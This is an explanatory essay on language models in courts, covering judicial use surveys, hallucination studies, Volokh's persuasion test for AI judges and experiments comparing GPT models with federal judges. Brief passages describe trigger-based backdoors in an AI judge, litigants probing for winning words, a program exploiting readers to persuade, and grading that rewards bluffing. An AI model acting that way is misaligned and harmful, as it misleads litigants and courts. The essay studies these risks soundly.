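# Language models as assistants to judges, and whether their reasoning can persuade the public

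## What courts ask language models to do, and why judges give reasons

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests in writing. Judges in many countries now use these models to look up law, summarize the parties' filings and draft rulings, and some scholars would let a model decide cases. Courts justify their power largely by giving reasons, and a judge who takes away someone's money or liberty has to explain why. People often merge two questions about reasons written by a model. The first is whether the parties and the public accept them. The second is whether that acceptance is good evidence that the decision was sound.

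### One motion and the jobs in it

An employer sued for age discrimination in a US federal court may ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to settle. The judge then has a brief from each side and volumes of supporting emails, personnel records and depositions (sworn testimony from before the trial). For *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Wu (2026) interviewed several judges who already use models. One of them, Xavier Rodriguez of the federal trial court in western Texas, chose this kind of motion as his example.

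Judges first use language models to find the law. Samantha Jessner, a trial judge in Los Angeles, told Wu that she asks her tool for the controlling California authorities on a given subject. Most such tools link to the cases they cite, but the judge still has to read the cases and work out which ones govern. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, advises against this use because it considers a model a poor way to find anything the judge cannot verify independently. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* summarises a webinar at which speakers raised the further problem of slant. A model asked for a legal framework in employment discrimination may tilt it toward the defence, even if every citation is accurate, because so much of the commentary online takes the defence side.

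Rodriguez next uploads all the evidence and asks the model to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. He can check the passages it lists, but the list won't show him a remark the model missed. For this reason the English guidance, which accepts summarising as a useful task, adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents". Rodriguez also has the model build a timeline of the case, which he reviews. Building one used to take his law clerks (the young lawyers who assist a judge) between half an hour and an hour. Before the hearing he may ask the model for questions to put to the lawyers and for weak points in the plaintiff's argument, but he does his own preparation as well.

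The next step is writing the ruling. In areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez sometimes decides the motion and then has the model draft the reasons. The judge at this stage decides who wins, edits the text and signs it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that an advisory committee of the New York state courts set a similar limit, allowing judges to delegate drafting to a model but not judgment.

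A judge could also ask a model who should win before making up her mind. She could still disagree with the recommendation, but her work would otherwise be much like reviewing someone else's. Asking for research can come close to this, because some motions depend only on whether the law supports a party's position. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that his court asks its tool to analyse the law on the basis of the parties' pleadings, and that the tool answers whether a position is "supported good law".

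Up to this point the model is a judicial assistant, because a human signs the decision. If the model decides the case, a human's only role is to hear an appeal, if the system allows one. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, does not expect courts in Europe to let models decide cases in the foreseeable future, partly because such systems cannot yet justify their outcomes clearly. The American law professor Eugene Volokh would allow it if the model's written opinions persuaded readers as well as human judges' opinions do.

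Automation bias and anchoring matter more as judges delegate more. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to let a first draft or number influence a later judgment. Checking works better against automation bias than against anchoring, because a judge can verify every citation in a proposed ruling and still read the evidence with its conclusion in mind. Hendrickx describes an Indian High Court judge who asked ChatGPT for a summary of the case law on bail and then denied bail to a man accused of assault and murder. The judge said the chatbot had played no part in the decision. Hendrickx replies that nobody can rule out an unconscious influence, which is a fair suspicion but not a measurement. Rodriguez's practice of deciding before drafting is a sensible precaution against anchoring by the draft, but it does not protect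 him from omissions in an earlier summary.

### How a model writes, and why it invents

During training, a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When a user types a question, the model picks a likely next piece of text, adds it to what is already there, and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether a case exists. Legal citations have a regular form (two names, a volume, a series, a page), so a model can easily produce one that looks right but refers to no real case. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a hallucination.

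*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two sources. The first is statistical. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and it does this badly when a fact appears only once in its training text. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Obscure trial court rulings are probably much like birthdays in this respect.

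The second source is the way developers grade their models. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner sets. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

by answering, and this is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model does best to stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure. With t at zero a wrong answer costs nothing and guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to bluff.

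Legal publishers' main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches relevant documents from a database and the model writes its answer from them, usually with links. The model then no longer has to rely on memory for the text of a case. But the search may fetch the wrong document, the model may misread the right one, and when the search finds nothing useful, the model still tends to guess, as it learned to in training. An early test, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), found errors of this kind in 17% to 33% of answers from the research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, fewer than from GPT-4 on its own. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best combination, which used GPT-5, 20% of answers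 on data protection law and 8% on the civil code contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. In the worst, built on a small older model, close to half did. Most of the faulty answers contained only one such claim. The systems did especially badly on false-premise questions that legal experts had written by hand, which is a problem for courts because each side's brief tries to get its own premises accepted.

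Newer models have come out since GPT-5, but a search tool still does not help all of them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and found that 27 did better with a search tool than without one, while six did worse. The best model with the tool scored 7.78 out of 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use. Invented citations can also be a small share of the errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, only 1.6% of 5,140 citations pointed to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and the weakest model got 23.1% right.

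Progress has not been steady either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were bogus, compared with 1.23% from the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as bogus only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The count leaves out altered quotations and real cases cited for things they do not hold, so the true error rate is higher.

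*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (LawSites, 2025) reports that both legal and general models matched or beat human lawyers on the accuracy of legal research in a comparison by the testing company Vals AI. But judges now have to do a different kind of checking. Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Invented material has already appeared in signed court orders, in Mississippi and elsewhere.

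### How many judges use them

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from their list of 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly; 19.6% did so monthly, 19.6% rarely, and 38.4% never. Legal products were more popular than general chatbots. The AI tools of the research service Westlaw were the most used, at 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

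Judges mostly reported using models for tasks from the early stages of the motion, most often legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only 1.8% (two judges) used a model to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, while 4.5% used one to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". Judges believed that their staff use models somewhat more, though several said they did not know. About 29% had attended training from their court administration, while 45.5% said that it had offered none. One judge in five formally forbids AI in chambers, one in three permits it, and about one in four has no official policy.

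When a later question asked what they used AI for, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those had just reported using one of the named tools. The share of users is therefore about half or about three-fifths, depending on the question. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and 78% of the sample never replied. The true share in the sample could range from 14%, if none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used a model, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but enthusiasts may have answered because the subject interests them, or users may have kept quiet because their use embarrasses them, and we can't tell which from the survey. The survey does show that dozens of federal judges have tried these tools and that few of those who answered report using them for the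 decision itself. Only six appeals judges replied, so it shows almost nothing about them.

For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states in late 2025. The researchers had picked early adopters, so all 13 used models. All insisted that judges must still make the decisions. According to Law360, in *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several compared the model to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Some had experimented with using models to draft opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. Several had stopped using models for legal research because checking the output took as much time as the models saved.

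Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. Hendrickx cites a 2024 UNESCO survey across more than 90 countries, in which 6% to 9% of judges reported using a chatbot for work daily or weekly. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft's Copilot on their official platform, and that deployment is outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people the courts serve.

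### What the reasons are for

The duty to give reasons legally requires a court to explain its decision to the parties and the public. Hendrickx treats it as part of the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Most civil law countries, where codes are the main source of law, include the duty in their statutes, and Belgium includes it in its constitution. Common law countries have no general duty, though particular rules may call for reasons, as the US federal rule on summary judgment does.

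In Europe, the duty to give reasons is formal. The European Court of Human Rights requires a judge to answer only the arguments that could change the outcome, and it requires that the judgment be reasoned, not that the reasoning be correct. A language model can easily meet this standard. Whether its text also serves the purposes of giving reasons is a separate question, and the answer depends on the purpose.

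If the employee loses the motion, the ruling should state whether the judge thought the remarks about her age were too vague, too old, or made by a colleague who had no say in her dismissal. The reason affects whether and how she should appeal. Reasons also let outsiders check the court. Hendrickx cites the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that publicity guards against the arbitrary use of judicial power. A model's draft may serve both purposes well, provided that it states the judge's actual grounds for the decision.

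Having to give reasons also disciplines the judge. When she writes out the ground for a decision, she sometimes finds that it is unsound and changes her mind. Early adopters regard it as safe for the judge to decide first and then have a model write the reasons. This keeps her from anchoring on the model's draft, but she never tests her conclusion by writing out the reasons herself. The practice differs from the long-standing American one of letting law clerks write first drafts, because a clerk who cannot make the argument work can tell the judge so, whereas a model instructed to justify an outcome will normally produce a justification. Hendrickx suggests a better use, in which the judge submits her own reasoning and the model criticises it.

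In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts differ from elections and negotiations in how people take part, because each side in court has a right to present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in its favour. That right is worth little if the decision does not respond to the arguments. On Fuller's view, the summarising stage is therefore riskier than it seems. If the model's summary of the employee's brief omits her best point and the judge works from the summary, the judge will not have considered that point, however good the final opinion is.

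For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about the police and the courts. Their belief that these authorities were legitimate predicted their obedience better than fear of punishment did. That belief depended heavily on procedural fairness, meaning how fairly an authority reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. People who felt that an official had listened to them and treated them with respect were more willing to accept a result they disliked. The study relied on people's own accounts of their conduct, so it is better evidence about attitudes than about behaviour.

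Fuller and Tyler both address the legitimacy of courts, but in different senses. A court has normative legitimacy if its authority is justified, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it is. Hendrickx combines the two, defining legitimacy as the property of being worthy of an institutional role and of leading people to believe that the authority is proper and just. She then concludes that legitimacy depends on how society sees the courts. The two kinds often go together, since an open and careful court tends to earn trust, but a court can have one without the other. The employee might read a clear, courteous, model-written ruling, feel that the judge had treated her fairly, and decide not to appeal. A survey would record her as satisfied with the court, even though the ruling misstates the holding of the case it depends on.

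## The proposal to accept AI judges whose opinions persuade

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, asked readers to imagine a program that regularly beats human lawyers at writing legal briefs. No such program existed then, and he allowed that none ever might. If one did, he argued, the same technology could produce a judge, and courts should accept that judge if its written opinions persuade expert readers as well as human judges' opinions do and engineers can protect it against hacking. The argument has become practical now that some judges have models draft their rulings.

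### From drafting to deciding

Volokh starts with uses of AI that few people would mind, such as interpreting for witnesses who speak no English, and moves gradually toward judging. After interpreting and writing briefs, the software takes on the job of a staff attorney, a lawyer whom the court employs to help its judges. The judge decides who wins and on what ground, and the software writes up the decision. Judge Rodriguez in Texas already does something close to this in areas of law he knows well. A brief-writing program would need few changes to do this job, mainly a more judicial tone and more serious treatment of the losing side's arguments.

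Next, the software proposes the result. It could write one opinion for each possible outcome and let the judge adopt whichever persuades her. Or it could choose for itself, by predicting how persuasive each opinion would be. Volokh gives a formula for this. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of opinion o to a particular group of readers. The software proposes a result a for which no other result b in R gives

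P(M(b)) > P(M(a))

and the draft it hands to the judge is M(a). Neither the law nor the evidence appears in the formula. They count only through P, on the assumption that readers who know the law will reject an opinion that gets it wrong.

Finally, the software decides cases itself, a step Volokh calls the AI Promotion. He compares it to a law firm making an associate a partner. The firm checks the associate's briefs one by one for years, then makes a single overall judgment and stops checking. If judges find that they almost never have to correct the software's drafts, he would stop checking those too. This would save money and remove the human reviewer's prejudices, for instance in favour of good-looking litigants or lawyers who gave to the judge's election campaign. He accepts that the United States would have to amend its constitutions first. He suggests trying the idea in private arbitration,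 where both parties can consent to it, and he would let a council of humans review the most contested constitutional questions.

### The test

Volokh names his test after John Henry, the railroad worker in an American folk song who beats a steam drill in a race and then dies of the effort. In his illustration, a program and ten average human performers all do the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. For AI judges, the tasks are cases to decide, and the panel might be retired judges. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human judges' opinions do.

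The human contestants have to come from the group that the program would replace. A program meant for a trial court competes with ordinary trial judges, and one meant for the Supreme Court competes with the respected appeals judges whom presidents usually consider. The program just has to match their average, because the courts can't hire only the best judges. If the human judges' opinions persuade the panelists 68% of the time, for example, a program that also scores 68% passes. Volokh leaves open whether a majority of the panel is enough or whether cautious organisers should require more.

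Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if the panelist agrees with the result, though she need not have changed her mind. He does not count the praise lawyers often give to an opinion they find persuasive even though they think the wrong side won.

Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the test because lawyers disagree about what is fair or correct, and a single lawyer may find several answers defensible. Each panelist can still say whether an opinion convinced her, and her answer reflects whatever she thinks a good ruling needs. For disputed facts, such as whether a witness lied, he would score the software on accuracy, using cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later.

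The condition about hacking matters because tampering with a program may affect every case in the state, while bribery corrupts one judge at a time. Volokh imagines hackers who make the program rule their way only when a filing contains some trigger, and litigants who discover that certain irrelevant words happen to win cases. Litigants could find such words by running thousands of versions of a brief through a public program, but keeping the program secret would prevent outside groups from testing it for bias. Volokh has no solution, and expects courts to borrow one from the armed forces and security agencies, which will face the same problem. His "tentative sense" is that the danger does not rule out AI judges altogether, but that conclusion depends on engineering that nobody had yet done.

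### Judgment, compassion and public acceptance

The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argued that a machine cannot really follow rules, because following rules requires being committed to them and living among people who share them. Volokh replies by imagining two machines: Judge Hal, which works from programmed rules of law, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby regardless of how it works internally.

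He treats compassion the same way. He wants compassionate judgments from a court, even if the machine producing them cannot feel mercy. The organisers can ask the panel which contestant's rulings are the wisest and most compassionate. If the program wins, he sees no reason to prefer a judge who feels mercy but gives worse sentences.

Volokh openly accepts that the software's opinion would make the best case for the result rather than truthfully explain how the software reached it. He says human judges are not so different, since they often can't tell why they believed one witness over another and find the reasons afterwards. This is plausible for credibility and discretionary calls, but less so for points of law, where a judge can often name the precedent that changed her mind.

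Volokh takes public hostility more seriously. He writes that if people refuse to accept AI judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the refusal is irrational. But he expects the hostility to fade, and cites American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. An AI judge would not be friends with the lawyers or have to run for election, and it could explain every ruling on every motion, while busy human judges often issue a single line. It would also be cheap and fast, and he suspects that this advantage would outweigh people's unease.

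### Does persuading the panel show that a decision is sound?

The central step in Volokh's argument is that panelists who are persuaded believe the result is legally correct, and that it makes no sense to call a judge bad at judging if its rulings keep convincing us. This establishes what the panelists believe, but whether they are right depends on what material they saw and what convinced them.

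In the age discrimination case, suppose that six weeks before dismissing the employee, her manager wrote in an email that the team needed "people with a longer runway", and that her sales had been falling for two years. The employer asks for summary judgment. A good model could write one opinion granting the motion and another denying it within minutes, and neither would need to contain a false sentence. The first could rest on the undisputed sales figures and the possibility that "runway" refers to how long someone has committed to a project, and conclude that no reasonable jury could find that she lost her job because of her age. The second could rest on the rule that a judge at this stage must read ambiguous evidence in the employee's favour, and on the facts that the manager who wrote the email also decided to dismiss her and that a younger colleague with similar sales kept his job.

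Suppose that eight out of ten retired judges agree with the first opinion and seven out of ten similar judges agree with the second, with each group reading only one opinion. If the two groups are alike, at least five judges in ten (8 + 7 − 10) would accept either result, depending on which opinion they read. The court cannot both grant and deny the motion, so the agreement of those five is strong evidence that the writing is persuasive but almost no evidence of how the court should rule. Volokh's formula would pick the first opinion, by eight to seven. The extra vote might reflect the merits, but it might also reflect a model's slant toward employers.

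The first opinion also leaves out the younger colleague, so a panelist who reads only that opinion cannot know that he exists. Volokh does not require the panelists to read the record, and without it even an excellent lawyer, who can catch a bad inference, cannot tell that a fact is missing.

Volokh could fix much of this by giving the panelists the briefs, the record and both opinions. His test already does some of this, since the panelists see how several contestants handled the same case, and some of the human contestants may have ruled the other way. If eight in ten panelists still agree with the first opinion after reading everything, that is decent evidence that it is right, and we seldom have better evidence about a human judge's rulings. Volokh could add that a clever law clerk can also write both opinions, and nobody holds this against the judge who signs one of them.

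A harder problem is that the program is built to produce whatever persuades the panel, whereas a conscientious human judge tries to get the law right and hopes that readers will agree. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of experience in resisting manipulation. But that experience is with human advocates, and a program tuned to the judges' reactions may exploit weaknesses that no advocate ever found. He concedes a related problem with rulings that depend on predicting the effects of a new legal rule, where the panel may reward predictions that share its own errors.

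Volokh still regards the panel as the best measure available. But he wanted to test fact-finding against known answers, and parts of the law allow a similar test. The organisers could include cases where a controlling precedent settles the question and neither brief mentions it. They could also submit the same case twice with the parties' race changed, which Volokh recommends as a check for prejudice. The case for using a program would be much stronger if it passed these checks in addition to the panel's. Researchers have begun controlled tests of how models apply the law.

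### When good opinions become cheap

The clever law clerk would need days to write both opinions. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) bases an objection on that effort. He argues that legal systems have always depended on persuasive argument being scarce. It takes years to train a lawyer and many hours to craft an argument, so people seldom find it worthwhile to litigate against clear law. Re also expects fewer judges to change their minds while writing an opinion once a model can produce something plausible for any position.

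If a model can argue as convincingly for unsound results as for sound ones, a convincing opinion gives a reader no evidence that the result is sound, though it may be better written than one without a model's help. Suppose judges write a convincing opinion nine times in ten when their result is sound and three times in ten when it is unsound. A reader who starts out thinking that a result is as likely to be sound as not should put the chance at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, after reading a convincing opinion. If every judge has a model that writes a convincing opinion nine times in ten whatever the result, the calculation becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), and her estimate stays at 50%.

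Re describes three ways readers might react, and thinks each will happen at some point. In the best case, models make the strongest possible argument for both sides, poor litigants argue as well as rich ones, and it becomes clear which side is right or that the law has no answer. Courts might have to publish an automated dissent with every ruling, so that the public could see what the judges had passed over. In a worse case, models write for factions. An opinion on gun rights might be perfect for conservatives or for liberals, and would make that side more certain without persuading the other.

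In the third case, people stop reading opinions because they know from using the same tools that the judge could have asked for an equally good opinion for the other side. Easy cases start to look hard, because the side with the weak position now has a sophisticated argument too. Re describes a sort of arms race in which judges use models to make their opinions more appealing and protect their standing, while the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. Eventually, people assess a ruling by who voted for it, which interest groups applaud it and what commentators they trust say about its consequences, and the court looks much like a legislature.

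Judges could try to restore the scarcity by giving up AI tools. Re imagines them ruling aloud from the bench right after oral argument and earning admiration, as chess grandmasters still do even though computers beat them. But he warns that judges, who have an interest in keeping their jobs, may talk about human wisdom whether or not they have any.

Re says this is speculation, and it assumes that nearly everyone will have very good tools. If he is right, the change would undermine AI judges more than human ones. Volokh says that an AI judge has no personal character for us to trust and that only its written justifications can make us accept its decisions. When readers stop giving weight to written justifications, a human judge can still rely on her reputation and her oath.

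Volokh can answer that his panel differs from the general public, because the organisers can pay panelists to read opposed opinions side by side. A comparison may be informative even when a single opinion is not. If a model argues both sides equally well, any remaining advantage is more likely to come from the merits. The public could then trust an AI judge as it trusts a medicine, because of the trials it has passed. I think this reply saves the test, but the employee who loses her case would have to look to the program's test results for reassurance, because the opinion addressed to her would no longer provide it.

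### What people come to want from courts

The panelists' own values may also shift. Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which puts standardisation above discretion. Because AI adjudication is efficient and at least appears impartial, they expect it to encourage a shift toward codified justice and to benefit from that shift. They think the effect will be greatest where people have most valued discretion, including in criminal cases and appeals.

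The same article gives the example of a murder law that requires the killer to have had a "malignant heart". Suppose that software gets accurate results by concentrating on what it can measure. A defendant who insists on the moral question then seems to be causing delay. Legislators could solve the problem by removing the moral element from the definition of murder, and the software would then apply the new law almost perfectly.

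This could happen even if every program passed Volokh's test, because panelists who had lived with codified justice for twenty years might sincerely find it more persuasive. Volokh, who had read a draft of the article, addresses a related worry, that AI judges would stay the same while society changed. He would rerun the test every three years, with panelists serving staggered terms of perhaps eighteen years so that passing moods had less effect. Retesting would keep the software in line with the panel, but the software could still shape the panelists' views. He might fairly reply that a change in values is not always a loss, since defendants who have been harmed by a judge's discretion may prefer a rule.

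Re and Solow-Niederman also fear that AI adjudication will make the legal system harder to understand, more alienating and more disillusioning. They think the most promising response is for governments to do more to shape the market for AI adjudication. On disillusionment, Volokh reports their concern that companies selling AI judges will damage trust in the courts generally by advertising the failings of human judges. He thinks airing those failings would do more good than harm.

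### Whether machine-made law can keep its authority

Even if software decided every case correctly, its opinions might still lack the authority of law. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls this the "hard" problem, and it would remain even if the software's text matched a human judge's word for word. He borrows the term from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it about consciousness. Avery calls accuracy, bias, transparency and privacy "easy" problems because we can at least imagine what would solve them.

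Some of the arguments Avery collects are based on the view that law is something people do by deliberating together. He imagines a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. Software could process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and return a correct decision. But a hearing is also meant to give her a person who listens to her, answers her arguments and takes responsibility for the answer. Other arguments concern the judge's point of view. A human judge can hold a reason as her own, give it up when she hears a better one, and take the blame if she was wrong. On this view, a program without consciousness can only imitate these things.

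Volokh can reply that many litigants get no such hearing now, and that a full written answer from a machine is better than one line from a person. This reply handles the concern about attention well but is weak on responsibility, because a longer answer does not give the woman anyone to hold to account. She could perhaps blame the officials who chose the program, as we blame a president for a bad appointment. Volokh thinks the judge's inner life is irrelevant if the rulings are good. The disagreement is about what a judgment is for. Someone who wants disputes settled correctly and cheaply has little reason to care who wrote the judgment, but someone who thinks the state owes a person an explanation from another person has good reason to care.

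Avery also appeals to law's "halo", the legal philosopher Donald Regan's term for the respect that people feel for a rule because it is law. In Avery's experiment, people gave an identical ruling less moral authority when AI had researched and drafted it, and somewhat less even when AI had done only the research. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* reports that 2,246 Kenyans saw no overall difference in legitimacy between rulings that relied on a human researcher and those that relied on a program. Avery warns that the studies behind his argument are few and fairly small.

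Such surveys measure perceived legitimacy, while the hard problem as Avery states it is about normative legitimacy. He tries to connect the two by analogy, saying that if an object looked exactly like an apple but nobody who picked it up sensed that it was food, we might conclude that it was not an apple. This seems wrong about apples, since a real one would feed people whatever they felt about it. The analogy works better for money, which is worth something only because people accept it, and law may be partly like money. If so, Volokh can point out that acceptance can grow as well as shrink, as it did for in vitro fertilisation. But he would then have to wait for acceptance before promoting the software, and he could not use his test to find out when it had come, because the panelists never know which opinions a machine wrote.

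## GPT-4o and GPT-5 in experiments first run on federal judges

Volokh would assess a program by whether its opinions persuade experts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran instead tested which details of a case changed a model's verdict. They used two cases that earlier researchers had given to federal judges in several versions. Such an experiment can reveal influences on a verdict that the written opinion doesn't mention.

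The results bear on an old dispute about judges. Formalists believe judges decide cases by legal rules alone, while realists believe other considerations, such as sympathy, morality or policy, also influence them. Some realists add that this influence is often good, which needs a separate argument.

### The war-crimes appeal

The first case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding an army that attacked civilians, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide the appeal. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while the others received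 a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversal.

The researchers also varied the general's identity. He was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and had helped to run a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the general's character.

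*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 American law students. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then ran the experiment on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 25 times for each of the four combinations. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. It received the facts and both briefs in full. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression estimates in *Judge AI*.

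| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 93% of the time and Horvat's 56%, and the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. They upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him, but with about eight judges per combination of defendant and precedent, that could be chance. The finding that precedent had no effect has more support, because Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar appeal and found the same.

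The students and GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant sympathy for either man. When the precedent switched from supporting conviction to supporting reversal, the share of convictions upheld fell from 92% to 60% among the students and from 98% to 76% for GPT-4o. The model was therefore a rather weak formalist, since it usually upheld the conviction even when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding convictions, because appeals courts usually affirm. Upholding a conviction against the precedent was not strictly a mistake, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding.

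None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's character. Those in Vuković's case discussed specific direction, with no sign that his behaviour had counted against him. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen, which GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions and never discussed policy, while 63% of the students discussed policy.

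### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, mostly without success. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, the model answered 17 or 18 for every combination of defendant and precedent. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, the defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the precedent stopped having one.

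GPT-4o could describe realism well enough. Posner and Saran gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cavers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether the killing was murder. It predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction. But when told to take a realist approach itself, it upheld the conviction every time and explained why the existing rule was good policy.

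Only one prompt, which asked the model to say as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right, produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran count this as a step toward how the human judges behaved. By their description, however, the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges had done so less often.

Posner and Saran also reran the appeal on six newer models, and all but GPT-4.1 produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy affected the decisions of Llama 4 Scout and some runs of other models. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o may have removed the subtle cues about character. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up, because those cues appeared only in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Its decisions differed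 from the judges' by an average of about 59 percentage points, roughly the difference expected if it followed the precedent every time.

### The car accident

Posner and Saran turned to a more ordinary case because American judges rarely handle international war-crimes appeals. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap in 2019, after the experiment on human judges.) The judge only has to choose which state's law applies.

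Suppose the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska at the time. Rodgers has since moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, and Parker sues him there.

- A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. That is Kansas, so Parker gets $250,000.
- A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which its supreme court has taken to be the state where both parties lived. That is Nebraska, so Parker gets $750,000.

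The researchers also swapped Kansas and Nebraska, and they made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic person, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide one version each. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave all eight versions to GPT-5 in 2025, 25 times each.

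| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Law the court should apply | Parker gets | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

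GPT-5 gave the designed answer in 100% of its runs, while 52% of the judges (32 of 61) did. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The judges chose Nebraska law, under which Parker is paid in full, 70% of the time when it was the designed answer and 68% of the time when it was not, so overall the law made almost no difference to their choices.

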